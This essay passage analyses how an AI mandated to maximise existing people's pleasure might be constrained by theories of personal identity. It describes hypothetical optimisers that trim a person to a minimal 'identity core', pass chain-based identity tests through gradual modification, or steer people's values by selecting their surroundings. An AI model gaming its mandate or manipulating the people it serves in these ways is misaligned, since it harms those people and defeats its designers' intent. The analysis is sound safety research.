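Shulman and Bostrom use that percentage to argue for compromise. For a total utilitarian, giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent of resources and humans 0.01 percent would be about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. For humans, it might be more than 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because total resources would be so large. In the 2023 work, they list several possible minimums and support the more generous ones less strongly. One would give each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's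 resources, or eight millionths in total for 8 billion people. Another would give present humanity control of a significant fraction, such as 10 percent.

Although the agreement is easy to recommend beforehand, it is hard to maintain once humans are a tiny minority. As Hibbard warns, an AI that treats the guarantee as a constraint on its real goal has a reason to remove it, so the guarantee needs to be part of the AI's goal. Bostrom and Shulman also consider "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties could build one together, or the less capable party could design it and let the other inspect it, which would make hidden tricks less likely. But humans would be the less capable party here, and they might not be able to design one that was good enough.

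Another option is to make new minds that want humans to keep their share. Many people would think it wrong to engineer a child's preferences to secure the child's agreement, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is also wrong with digital minds. They think the cases differ, because the makers of a digital mind have to give it some preferences and may be able to add this one without causing the inner conflict that a human might suffer. But they warn that consent is weak evidence of good treatment when the makers have engineered it, and that designers should try not to create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

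Whether the guarantee is fair to newcomers depends on how well they live under it. The minds in the example have 10,000 units of welfare each, ten times as much as a human, and the guarantee only stops them from having more. If they had lives barely worth living while the humans kept 91 percent of everything, they could fairly object. A guaranteed share for existing people is easiest to justify if newcomers also arrive with an endowment that the humans can't take away.

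Designers also need to decide what happens to a share when its owner dies. If it returns to the common pool, each death frees a unit of resources that would yield a million units of welfare for digital minds, so the AI has a strong reason to let people die. If the owner can leave it to an heir, the AI gains much less from the death, and people can decide whether children or digital minds should succeed them.

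## What makes a converted being the same beneficiary

A guaranteed share protects a beneficiary's resources only while she exists, and it doesn't stop an AI from rebuilding her. Suppose the AI turns Maria, a beneficiary, into something that feels a thousand times as much pleasure. If the result is still Maria, a hedonist would say the AI has served her extremely well. If it isn't, the AI has killed her and given her share to someone else.

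Philosophers call this a question of numerical identity, meaning whether something is one and the same thing as before. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit contrasts it with similarity, using the example of a white billiard ball that someone paints red. The ball looks different but is still the same ball. Similarly, people who say a woman is no longer the same person since her accident mean that her character has changed, not that she has died. Whether someone stays on a list of beneficiaries depends on numerical identity, so a drastic change in Maria's character does not automatically remove her.

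### Five accounts of survival

On the simplest account, animalism, a person is a human organism and survives as long as that organism stays alive. This gives the right answer in every ordinary case, and it lets people say that they were once fetuses, which have no memories to pass on. *Personal Identity Theory*, a chapter on bioethics, illustrates the main objection with an imaginary surgery. Surgeons move Alfred's cerebrum, the part of the brain that holds his memories and character, into the head of Bill, whose own cerebrum they have removed. Someone wakes up in Bill's body with Alfred's memories and plans. Animalists have to say that this person is wrong to think he is Alfred, because Alfred is still lying mindless in his original body.

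Other philosophers think a person goes wherever the working brain goes, so Alfred wakes up in Bill's body. Jeff McMahan defends a view of this kind, though by "brain" he means only the regions responsible for consciousness (McGee 2016, *We Are Human Beings*). On this view, a person doesn't need memory or character to survive. The capacity for experience is enough, and a newborn baby and a patient with severe dementia both have it.

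Most philosophers writing on the subject since the early twentieth century prefer some psychological account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*. But personal identity can't depend on memory alone. Suppose a student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, but as an old woman she remembers only her legal career. If memory decides identity, the old woman is the lawyer and the lawyer is the student, yet the old woman is not the student, which is impossible.

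Later versions avoid this by using chains. Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when the memories, beliefs, intentions and character of the later stage depend in the right way on those of the earlier one. They are psychologically continuous when an overlapping chain of strong connections joins them, as it joins the old woman to the student. The chain continues through dreamless sleep, because most of a sleeper's beliefs last until morning. Philosophers disagree about what "the right way" is. If a machine copied the contents of Maria's brain into another brain and wiped the original, Sydney Shoemaker would say that she had moved to the new brain, but Peter Unger would disagree.

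Narrative accounts address a different question, which is what makes an experience or action truly someone's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) explains that, on these accounts, it depends on the experience or action's place in the story that the person tells about their own life. Such a story presupposes that the same subject had the experiences, so it can't by itself settle whether Maria still exists, but designers could use it as an additional test.

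The remaining possibility is that identity is a further fact beyond continuity of body or mind, such as having the same soul. Trenton Merricks denies that there is any informative test of identity, and treats physical and psychological continuity as evidence of survival that may not guarantee it. Parfit thinks that souls might have existed but that we have no good evidence for them. A further fact would be of little use to designers, because neither they nor the AI could check it. Asking the converted being wouldn't help, since a mere replica of Maria would also be convinced that she was Maria.

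### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

In Parfit's view, most of what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, which usually accompany identity but can occur without it. He rejects the assumption, which most people make, that they have a special reason to care about a future person only if that person will be them.

Parfit's argument has two premises. The first is that personal identity just consists in other facts, about bodies, brains and mental connections. The second is that if one fact just consists in others, only those other facts can matter in themselves. Parfit imagines that he is partly paralyzed, that his identical twin is dying of a brain disease, and that surgeons could graft his head onto his brother's healthy body. People who think that a person is a body must say that Parfit would die and his brother would wake up with a new head. Parfit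 would accept the operation anyway. Having a new body below the neck would not matter much in itself, and if his ceasing to exist would just consist in that change, then ceasing to exist can't matter much either.

Mark Johnston objects that the small facts may matter because together they make up something that matters. Parfit replies with the case of a patient who will never regain consciousness but whose heart still beats. If the heartbeat has no value in itself, he argues, it can't gain any just because the word "alive" still applies. This seems right about the patient, but it is less obvious that whether Maria still exists is also only a matter of which words apply.

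Another argument for Parfit's conclusion doesn't depend on that point. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of Maria's brain into a different body, and both recipients wake up with her memories and character. She can't be two people, and neither recipient has a better claim to be her, so many people who hold psychological theories of identity conclude that she no longer exists. If the surgeons had destroyed one half, she would have survived as the recipient of the other. But hardly anyone would ask the surgeons to do that, which suggests that people want something other than identity from survival.

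If Parfit is right, a mandate should not depend only on whether Maria still exists. Kowalczyk (2020), in *Persons, Populations, and Value*, argues that identity is unimportant in morality too, with consequences for population ethics. Designers who agree could drop the word "same" and tell the AI to serve whoever is psychologically continuous with the people on the list. This would be stricter in one respect than requiring the same organism or brain, because some of Maria's mind would have to survive.

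### Five ways to convert Maria

Suppose the AI considers five conversions:

- **Hedonium:** It dissolves Maria and makes her matter into uniform hedonium.
- **Bliss:** It keeps her in permanent bliss. Her memories and character stay in her brain, but she never uses them.
- **Loop:** It scans her, destroys her body and simulates her best moment again and again, forever.
- **Upload:** It replaces her brain cells with electronic parts over several years, while she goes on living as usual, until her mind runs on a computer and she no longer has a living body.
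- **Erasure:** It wipes out her memories and character but keeps her body alive and able to feel pleasure.

The table shows whether the result is still Maria.

| Account | Hedonium | Bliss | Loop | Upload | Erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same organism | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Same functioning brain | No | Yes | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Psychological continuity | No | Yes | Disputed | Usually yes | No |
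| Narrative | No | Doubtful | No | Yes, if the subject survives | No |
| Further fact | Probably not | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

On almost every account of personal identity, Maria would not survive being converted into hedonium, because nothing particular to her would be left. If the AI converted Maria and her neighbor, the two resulting lumps would be interchangeable. One possible exception is the minimalist accounts mentioned by Schechtman (2017) in *Personal identity*, on which a person survives as long as bare sentience continues. On these accounts, Maria might survive as hedonium if she never lost consciousness during the conversion. Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, argues that anyone who bases survival on an unbroken stream of experience must allow that a subject can survive without surviving as the same person. If so, the AI's mandate would have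 to specify whether it protects persons or subjects of experience.

On most accounts, Maria remains the same beneficiary in bliss, since she keeps her body, brain and memories. The narrative account makes this doubtful, because she no longer adds anything to her story. Defenders could say that being able to tell the story when asked is enough, but permanent bliss may prevent even that. Not everyone thinks this would be a bad outcome. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* says that in the technologically perfect world of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, the worst that could happen to anyone is perfect, safe bliss, and reports that Bostrom urges readers not to reject it by reflex.

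*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* describes a similar loop, in which a man is simulated over and over as he proposes and his girlfriend says yes. This would probably take far less computation than simulating the whole relationship each time. It is unclear under psychological accounts of identity whether the person in such a loop is the same beneficiary. If Maria is 60 and her best moment came at 27, each run starts with the memories and beliefs she had at 27 but lacks the 33 years since then. Nothing she feels in one run affects the next, either, so the loop endlessly copies one short episode instead of continuing her mental life. In niin & näin's *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with Schechtman, the interviewer recalls her comparison of identity to a piece of music, which unfolds over time, whereas the loop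 only repeats the same short passage.

The accounts disagree most about upload and erasure. Animalists must say that Maria dies when her last living parts are gone, even if the upload remembers her whole life and continues her plans. They must also say that she survives the erasure of everything she remembers and values. Psychological theorists say the opposite in both cases, except for those who, like Unger, require the same brain. On Parfit's view, the upload may keep everything that matters whether or not Maria still exists.

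*Personal Identity Theory* finds both the organism account and the brain account reasonable, and recommends policies that fit both. This is a cautious rule in a hospital, but it would forbid the AI from carrying out the upload and permit the erasure. The chapter also argues that improving an adult's mental abilities never turns them into someone else, and changes only how they understand themselves. That is reassuring about treatments doctors might offer, but an AI could use the same reasoning to justify much larger changes.

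### The cheapest core that passes

If an AI that maximizes existing people's pleasure converts one of them, Maria, into hedonium, it has reason to preserve her memories only if the resulting being needs them to still be Maria. A new being's pleasure wouldn't count toward the AI's goal. The part of a converted being that makes it the same person is its identity-bearing core, and the AI can't use the resources it devotes to that core to produce pleasure.

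Suppose, as before, that Maria has one unit of resources, that an unaltered human gets 1,000 units of welfare from it, and that hedonium yields a thousand times as much. Suppose also that the core itself yields no pleasure.

| Share of resources spent on memory and character | Pleasure produced | Value under the mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Maria unaltered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 900,000 | 900,000 |
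| 1% | 990,000 | 990,000 |
| 0.1% | 999,000 | 999,000, if still Maria |
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The identity requirement stops the AI from converting people entirely into hedonium, since the last step would reduce the value to zero. But the AI still has a reason to get as close as it can. Cutting the core from 1 percent to 0.1 percent gains 9,000 units, nine times what Maria could expect from the rest of an unaltered life. Doing this to all 8 billion people would gain 72 trillion units.

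A mind that spends 1 percent of its resources on memory and character could well be Maria on a psychological account. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* explains strong connectedness as the direct connections that hold to a significant degree from day to day in ordinary lives. That 1 percent therefore has to preserve roughly as much of Maria's mind as she would ordinarily keep overnight. The AI would have to store a lot of her mind, but Maria would not have to do much with it.

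Someone might reasonably object that a memory nobody will ever recall is only a record, because the blissful mind will never wake up and use it, as a sleeper can. The AI could meet this objection by waking Maria for one minute a year to think about her past, which would take about two millionths of her time.

The core also doesn't have to grow with the rest of Maria. If the AI eventually brought in enough distant matter to give each person 10,000 units of resources, a core that once took up 1 percent of her would take up a millionth.

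What the AI has to keep depends on the account. If a functioning brain is enough, it can discard Maria's memories and character and keep only the tissue that makes her conscious. If the organism is what counts, it has to keep a living body. Designers could require the result to count as Maria on all three physical and psychological accounts, so that the AI had to preserve her body, her conscious brain and her memories. This would rule out the loop, the upload and the erasure, but not the bliss. An entire unaltered human body takes one unit of resources, so even if the AI had to preserve one, it would make up only 0.01 percent of a being with 10,000 units.

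A harder identity requirement is that the pleasure be Maria's, which attaching her memories to a large pleasure machine doesn't guarantee. *Personal Identity Theory* describes epilepsy patients whose surgeons cut the main connections between the halves of the brain. Under experimental conditions, their conscious lives seem to divide in two, though philosophers dispute whether this makes two people. If Maria's core and the pleasure circuits had too few connections, the circuits might form a separate mind. Under its mandate, the AI would give that mind no weight, and Maria herself would feel almost nothing. Nobody knows how closely the AI would have to connect the two parts to make a single subject, but this requirement seems more likely to complicate the conversion than to prevent it.

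### Memory, agency and company

The blissful mind seems to lack much that people value. Designers could require that Maria actively remember her past, make and act on plans, or have contact with other people. Each requirement would exclude the mind described above, whose memories go unused, but it is hard to say what purpose the requirements serve.

Active memory, planning and contact with others are too strong as conditions of identity. A woman in dreamless sleep isn't remembering anything, a newborn makes no plans, and a castaway sees nobody, but all three still exist. *Personal Identity Theory* uses a similar point against the view that people can exist only while they are persons in a demanding sense. Someone in the early stages of dementia can reasonably fear the late stages for their own sake, which makes sense only if they expect to still exist then. A mandate that made active memory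 a condition of survival would stop covering these patients when they most needed protection.

Contact with others has the best claim to be part of identity, because Schechtman has defended an account that includes it. On this account, people persist by continuing to live a recognizably human life among others, who may keep someone's story going after she can no longer tell it herself. Patients with severe dementia therefore still count as the same people. The blissful Maria might too, as long as her family kept visiting her. If the AI converted them as well, nobody would be left to visit her, so whether she survived could depend on how many other people the AI had converted. *Personal Identity Theory* objects that a person's existence can't depend on other people's recognition. If a society didn't recognize newborns, the account would imply that no adult there had ever been a newborn.

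It seems more natural to treat memory, agency and company as parts of a good life than as conditions of identity. Maria would still exist in her bliss, but she would have lost things that were good for her. This also changes the AI's incentives. If friendship is a condition of identity, the AI will supply the least friendship that meets the condition, perhaps one acquaintance and a short conversation each year, because company takes a lot of computation to simulate. A hundred minds that all know each other need 9,900 representations of one another, while solitary minds need none. If friendship is part of Maria's welfare, the AI has a reason to provide more of it whenever the benefit outweighs the extra computation.

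*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* makes a parallel argument about value. A hedonist who hopes that maximizing pleasure would produce happy, human-like lives is relying on the uncertain claim that only beings with such lives can feel pleasure. It would be safer to say directly that pleasure is valuable only as part of something like a human life. Designers take a similar risk if they rely on a theory of identity to keep Maria from being turned into a mass of bliss with a tiny trace of her memory. The theory might be wrong, or the AI might find a core that satisfies it but takes fewer resources.

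Changing the account of welfare so that pleasure counts only within a life requires a reason for that limit, and the reason probably makes something other than pleasure valuable too. According to the essay, limiting the value of pleasure to beings with beliefs and desires might also leave out some animals. In Maria's case, the change means giving up the premise that her welfare is her pleasure, which the safeguard had kept. Without that premise, an AI could accept that the blissful mind is Maria and still have a reason not to create it.

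## How gradual modification gets past an identity requirement

An identity requirement would stop an AI from converting Maria into hedonium in one operation, because nothing of her would remain. But it may not stop the AI from changing her almost as much through small steps over forty years. If each step leaves someone who is plainly still Maria, and the AI compares her only with the person she was just before that step, it never has to refuse one.

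### Parfit's spectrum cases

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a surgeon who can alter a patient's mind by flipping switches. Each switch removes a few memories, adds a few false ones from Napoleon's life and moves the patient's character slightly toward Napoleon's. At one end of this "Psychological Spectrum" the surgeon does nothing. At the other end he flips every switch at once, and the person who wakes up has no psychological connection to the patient.

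Neighboring cases differ by a single switch, and it is hard to believe that losing a few more memories would end the patient's existence. If no single switch can make that difference, the patient survives even when the surgeon flips them all. Parfit adapted this argument from Bernard Williams, who had concluded that people go on existing as long as their brain is the brain of a living person.

That conclusion cannot be drawn in the "Combined Spectrum", where surgeons also replace the patient's cells with different ones. At the far end they have destroyed the patient and built a copy of Greta Garbo as she was at 30, who is clearly someone else. Either there is a sharp line somewhere in between, which nobody could ever detect, or the question of whether the patient survives has no answer in the middle cases. Parfit thought it has no answer, because someone who knew which cells and memories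 remained would already know everything about the case.

People could still set an arbitrary line, just as they could decide that ten grains of sand make a heap and nine do not. Parfit objected that such a line can't justify full concern for the person on one side and much less for the person on the other. An arbitrary line is probably less of a problem in an AI's mandate than in a theory of what matters, just as it is acceptable for the law to set a voting age. But designers would have to measure change from some fixed point, and comparing Maria with who she was one step earlier doesn't provide one.

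In Parfit's cases, every operation starts with the unaltered patient. An AI could instead flip the same switches in sequence, one a day for years. On psychological accounts of identity, the patient can survive this, even though flipping all the switches at once would break continuity and end his existence. Each day's person is strongly connected to the previous day's, so continuity holds all the way to Napoleon, unless the account also restricts how the changes may come about.

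### Why a chain test passes the whole sequence

Call each memory, belief, intention or trait that carries over from one stage of Maria's life to another a link. Let o(*i*, *j*) be the share of the links at stage *i* that still hold at stage *j*, and suppose the designers require an overlap of at least *t* between neighboring stages:

o(0, 1) ≥ *t*, o(1, 2) ≥ *t*, …, o(*n* − 1, *n*) ≥ *t*.

None of these conditions directly limits o(0, *n*), the share of the original Maria that remains at the end. If each step keeps 99 percent of the links that remain and replaces the rest, that share is 0.99ⁿ. It falls to 37 percent after 100 steps and to 0.7 percent after 500. Yet each stage shares 99 percent of its links with the stage before, so every step passes a 95 percent test.

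This calculation assumes that old and new links are equally likely to disappear. An AI that chose which ones to remove could work faster. If Maria had 10,000 links and each step replaced 100 of the original ones with new ones, none of the originals would be left after 100 steps, though neighboring stages would still overlap by 99 percent. With a threshold of *t*, passing the test at every step guarantees only that a share of 1 − *n*(1 − *t*) of the original links survives *n* steps. If the threshold is 95 percent, that share reaches zero after 20 steps.

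Parfit's own threshold is much lower. He counts a person today and a person yesterday as strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. He meant this as part of an account of identity, not a limit on what anyone may do to a mind. If an AI treated it as a limit and halved Maria's original connections every day, less than 1 percent of them would be left after a week.

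Raising the threshold only slows the process. At 99.9 percent, the AI would need about 4,600 even steps to bring the original links below 1 percent, or about twelve and a half years at one step a day.

### The path an optimizer would look for

An AI that maximizes existing people's pleasure would look for changes that add pleasure or free resources while keeping enough overlap to pass the test, rather than changes that make someone more like Napoleon. It could raise Maria's mood slightly and make her strive a little less, since unmet ambitions are frustrating. It could also have her consult her memories less often, since recalling the past takes time and computation that could go to enjoyment. Many people would welcome some of these changes.

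Suppose the AI raises a woman's daily pleasure by 1 percent every month. Each month it also cuts the time she spends on plans, the time she spends remembering, and the number of remaining psychological links to who she was at the start by 1 percent each. At first, she spends four hours a day on plans and one hour remembering.

| Month | Daily pleasure, compared with the start | Time on plans | Time remembering | Original links left |
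|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 hours | 1 hour | 100% |
| 100 | 2.7 times | 88 minutes | 22 minutes | 37% |
| 250 | 12 times | 19 minutes | 5 minutes | 8% |
| 500 | 145 times | 95 seconds | 24 seconds | 0.7% |

The AI can find this path without wanting to deceive anyone, just by searching for the plan that produces the most pleasure among those that pass the test. Maria may also become less likely to object over the months, because she remembers less of what she used to care about and is less inclined to strive for anything.

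No human brain could feel 145 times the usual pleasure, so at some point the AI would have to rebuild hers. Requiring that she keep the same brain might not prevent this. Parfit describes a surgeon who replaces a defective brain in a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of it and inserting a sound replica. Each new part becomes part of what is left of the brain, so Parfit assumes that the brain survives. If the surgeon removes all the old parts before inserting any new ones, the brain does not survive. Parfit compares this to a club that may admit a new member only when 49 existing members are present. The club can replace all fifty members one at a time, but not all at once. Instead of replicas, an AI could insert parts that are each slightly better at producing pleasure than the part they replace.

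### Three ways to limit the total

Designers could compare Maria at every stage with how she was on a reference date, give her a lifetime budget of change, or limit how fast she changes. The table applies one version of each rule to five cases. The budget and the speed limit count every link that Maria replaces or adds, and 1 percent of her links equals one point. The figures assume, only for illustration, that an ordinary person replaces 3 percent of their links each year.

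| | At least half the original links | At most 100 points in a lifetime | At most 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing up and aging, from 10 to 70 | Fails at 33 | Fails at 43 | Passes |
| Rapid recovery from depression | Passes if the record predates the illness | Uses as much as falling ill did | Fails |
| Dementia | Patient eventually fails; restoring her memory helps | Illness uses up points needed for a cure | Slow decline passes; a quick cure fails |
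| Chosen enhancement | Passes if it only adds | Passes until the points run out | Passes if slow enough |
| The AI's path to bliss | Stops at month 68 | Stops at month 100 | Only slows down |

Comparing Maria with her original self stops the modifications when her daily pleasure has about doubled, which seems a reasonable limit. David Lewis held a philosophical version of this requirement. According to *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001), he thought that a person's survival requires connectedness itself, not only a chain of connections, so a human body that outlived its connections to an earlier person would embody a different one.

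But people also fail this test in the course of ordinary life. Parfit says that he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years earlier. Values change as well as memories. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) review evidence that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and to their peers, while older people give more weight to emotional stability and close relationships. If the test decides who is still a beneficiary, a girl who is one at 10 no longer is at 33. If the AI has to make sure that she keeps passing the test, it must keep her from growing up. Updating the record every ten years would not help, because it would only make a chain with longer steps. Someone who kept half of her links each decade would have less than 1 percent of the original ones after seventy years.

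The reference date also matters when someone is ill. If the designers record Maria's mind while she is depressed, her hopelessness becomes part of the original and recovery counts as a loss. The test also permits any addition, because it measures only how much of the original remains. An AI could keep all her memories and attach them to a vast pleasure machine, which is the problem of the tiny core again.

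A lifetime budget has a different fault: it ignores the direction of change. If depression changes 30 percent of Maria's links and recovery changes them back, she has used 60 points to end up where she started. The designers could avoid penalizing ordinary life by raising the budget to 180 points, enough for the sixty years from age 10 to 70. But 180 points would also allow fifteen years on the AI's path, after which Maria would feel six times as much pleasure and have 16 percent of her original links. An ordinary 70-year-old retains about the same percentage from age 10, and the budget can't distinguish the two cases.

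A speed limit handles ordinary growth best but does the least to stop conversion. With a limit of 5 percent a year, the AI could bring Maria's original links below 1 percent in about 90 years, and people in Bostrom's model live for 1,400 years. Over that span, even a limit of 1 percent a year would leave less than one original link in a million. Preserving half of them would require a limit of about 0.05 percent a year, one-sixtieth of the assumed rate of ordinary change.

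It is also unclear why speed should matter in itself. Parfit could not believe that his life depended on whether a surgeon replacing parts of his brain inserted each new part before removing the next old one or removed all the old parts first, since the finished brain would be the same either way. A slow change gives Maria and her friends time to notice and reverse it, which is a good practical reason to limit the speed of risky treatments. But the extra time helps only if they still want to reverse the change.

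### Counting only the AI's influence

Most of these difficulties arise because the rules count every change, whatever produced it. Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on the AI's influence instead. They compare the preferences a person has under the AI's policy with those the person would have had under some baseline policy. The gap at time *t* is

Δ(*t*) = d(E[θₜ under π], E[θₜ under π₀]),

where θₜ stands for the person's preferences at that time, π for the AI's policy, π₀ for the baseline, E for the average over the ways things might turn out, and d for a measure of distance. The gap may never exceed a cap, and the sum of the gaps over the whole period may not exceed a budget. Designers could apply the same formula to memories and character. If Maria would have mellowed with age anyway, her mellowing uses up nothing.

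The cap limits the size of the gap itself, so it also stops slow drift, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on speed. After 500 months, Maria would still have to be close to where she would have been without the AI's influence. But the formula compares averages, which leaves a loophole. An AI that was equally likely to make her much bolder or much more timid might leave the average unchanged.

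If the baseline is no intervention, the rule also penalizes successful medicine. Suppose the AI cures a depression that would otherwise have lasted ten years. The gap then counts against the budget in each of those years. With dementia the gap widens, because the untreated Maria keeps declining, so the better the cure works, the more it resembles undue influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable for addiction and similar cases, and they suggest that in education the comparison could be with a human tutor. They leave the choice of baseline open, and much of the moral judgment lies in that choice. Under a mandate that lasts centuries, the no-intervention baseline also fails once Maria has passed the age at which she would have died without the AI, because it no longer contains a Maria to compare her with.

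### Changes that come about in the right way

Perhaps the size of a change is the wrong thing to limit. Suppose Maria gives up her ambition to run a large company. She might do this after a year's leave in which she reads, argues with friends and could return to work at any time. Or the AI might put a drug in her drinking water. Either way, she could end up with the same values and the same number of original links, but most people would object only to the drug.

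Parfit describes a "Narrow" version of the psychological account of identity that draws this distinction. It requires continuity to have its normal cause. Even a radical change of character preserves continuity if the person deliberately brought it about, or if it came from growing older or from certain kinds of experience. Radical and unwanted changes caused by direct tampering with the brain break continuity. Parfit prefers wider versions. He argues that someone with an artificial eye has something just as good as sight, and that continuity with an unusual cause can likewise be just as good as the ordinary kind. This is a fair argument about unusual ways of preserving a mind, but it gives much less support to unusual ways of altering one, which are what matter here.

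Other writers apply the distinction directly to values. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate permissible preference change from outright manipulation. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays on AI, holds that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Its essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* treats a change as illegitimate when something significantly impedes the person's ability to direct and correct it.

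This standard fits chosen enhancement well. Maria is allowed to change enormously if she understands what she is doing and can stop, and the AI must not hold her back. The standard fits the other cases less well. A ten-year-old doesn't direct her own upbringing, and a severely depressed patient may be unable to choose treatment. Treating dementia is legitimate even if the patient can no longer follow what the doctors are doing. Designers would need separate rules for people who can't direct their own changes, probably relying on guardians or on the person's earlier wishes.

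People may also disagree about which influences they accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that people have preferences about what changes their preferences. They generally welcome self-development through knowledge and experience, but not manipulation, which someone else carries out without their permission. The paper adds that manipulation need not be secret, so telling Maria how the AI influences her would not by itself make the influence acceptable.

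### Whether an AI could supply the right causes

An AI that controlled Maria's surroundings could change her in ways that looked legitimate whenever this suited its goal. It could choose her news, her colleagues, her doctors and the problems she faced at work. Before each year began, it could simulate thousands of versions of that year and select the one in which she read only true books, met only sincere friends and decided, after careful thought, to want less. She would be free to change course at any time, but the AI would have selected that year because it predicted that she wouldn't.

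Current systems can move people's values a little. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale and then discuss four of them with a chatbot. Participants did not know that the chatbot had instructions to argue for leniency when a rating was above five and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the average rating where the chatbot argued for leniency fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7 among the 26 people in the comparison who had also started with low ratings. Ratings hardly changed for scenarios that participants discussed with a neutral chatbot.

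The sample was small and young. The chatbot also always pushed ratings toward the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, though Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this drift as the explanation. They also infer that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated both chatbots as equally likable and convincing, but this evidence is only indirect. Shifts of 0.5 to 1.5 points are much smaller than the change needed to make someone content with permanent bliss. But they came from brief conversations, and an AI that controlled someone's life would have decades to influence them.

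Checking each influence separately therefore has the same weakness as checking each stage against the one before. Every book and conversation could pass, because the manipulation lies in how the AI selected them. A better rule would be based on the AI's reasons and give it no credit for pleasure that comes from changing what Maria values, much as Hibbard's filter gives none for making people easier to please. The AI would then lose its reason to lead Maria along this path, at least where the extra pleasure depended on her wanting less.

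The AI would still influence her without the reward, because it has to arrange her surroundings somehow and every arrangement will affect her. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will change those people's preferences, whether or not anyone intends it, and that leaving this effect out of the model doesn't solve the problem. It also observes that developers can steer people toward a chosen result simply by rewarding a system for achieving it, and that people already do this for purchases, education and emotional well-being. Banning all such rewards would prevent some good teaching and therapy as well as manipulation.

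### Drift without coercion

Human values could also change a great deal without anyone directing the change. Better drugs could weaken almost any appetite or fear. Brain implants could change what people enjoy, and genetic engineering could change what their children are disposed to want. Later generations would have no natural tendency to change back. People would have sensible reasons to use these technologies, perhaps to become less cruel, less anxious or less prone to grief.

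If an AI served people's wishes, the world it made would influence what they wished for next. Large majorities might approve of every step on reflection. After enough steps, people might have values that the first generation would have found unrecognizable and rejected even after fully understanding them. This could happen without deception or coercion, and there might be no particular step that anyone could identify as going too far.

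An AI capable of all this would probably see the danger, and an optimist could reply that it would warn people. But if its mandate is to serve what people want at the time, it has no reason to hold them to what their predecessors wanted. Another reply is that only some changes count as drift. People who stop supporting a policy because they learn it doesn't work still have the same basic aims, so designers could fix those aims and let everything else change. This would be a good solution if basic aims were easy to tell apart from derived ones, but most people could not say whether they value hard work for its own sake or for its results. A list that fixed the wrong aims would preserve mistakes as well as wisdom.

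Drift of this kind may not always be bad. Many people today are glad not to share their ancestors' values, though their ancestors might have been appalled by theirs. But drift toward bliss is a particular risk under a mandate that equates welfare with pleasure, because the AI would have a reason to grant each request for a little more contentment and no reason to discourage further ones. To stop Maria from reaching bliss by her own choices, the designers would have to limit what she may choose, even when she understands the change and nobody has pushed her toward it.

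## Identity in degrees, and beneficiaries who are copied

A mandate does not have to say exactly when Maria stops being the same beneficiary. Her claim on the AI could weaken as she becomes less connected to her earlier self, so that a future self with half the usual connections would count for half as much. This fits Parfit's spectrum cases, which suggest that there is no sharp boundary. It would also give the AI a reason to preserve more of her than the minimum needed to pass a test of identity.

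### Time-relative interests

McMahan works this out for ordinary human lives in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. The strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depends on the size of the benefit and on how closely their present self is related to the person who will receive it. The relations that matter are psychological connectedness, psychological continuity and an unbroken capacity for consciousness. *Severity and death* gives the account's formula for the badness of a death as *b* = *w* × *r*, where *w* is the welfare lost and *r* is the strength of those relations. On this account, a fetus that dies loses more years than a teenager does, but its death is a much smaller misfortune because it has almost no psychological link to the adult it would have become.

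McMahan thinks that staying conscious, by itself, gives a person only a little reason to care about her future. If a surgeon erased everything in Maria's mind but left her conscious, she would have reason to fear torture immediately afterward, but much less reason, or none, to look forward to pleasure. On this account, erasing her memories and character to make room for bliss does her almost no good, even though her brain survives.

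Other conversions do better. If Maria is left unaltered, she can expect 1,000 units of welfare, and if her connectedness to her future self averages one half, her present interest in that future is worth 500 units. A conversion that produced a million units would be worth more to her if her connectedness to the result were just over one two-thousandth. A graded account, unlike an identity test, therefore lets a successor's happiness make up for a weak connection to Maria.

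The graded account removes the incentive to trim Maria's identity-bearing core. Suppose a complete record of her memories and character takes up 1 percent of her resources, and connectedness falls in proportion to what the AI deletes. Keeping the whole record is worth 990,000 units. Keeping a tenth of it produces slightly more pleasure, but only a tenth of that pleasure counts, so the value is 99,900. The account also makes the slow path to bliss unattractive at the earlier rate of 1 percent a month, because the product of pleasure and connectedness falls slightly. If pleasure rose by 2 percent a month, the product would rise and the path would be attractive again.

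If a newborn with eighty good years ahead has a connectedness of 1 percent to her later self, her interest in living is weaker than a typical adult's interest in one more good year. But in a passage quoted in *The ethics of killing human/great-ape chimeras for their organs*, McMahan holds that killing any person is equally wrong, other things being equal, however little good the future holds for them. He thinks the wrongness of killing depends on the strength of the victim's interests only for beings below the threshold for the respect owed to persons. An AI's mandate would need a similar guarantee that explicitly covers babies.

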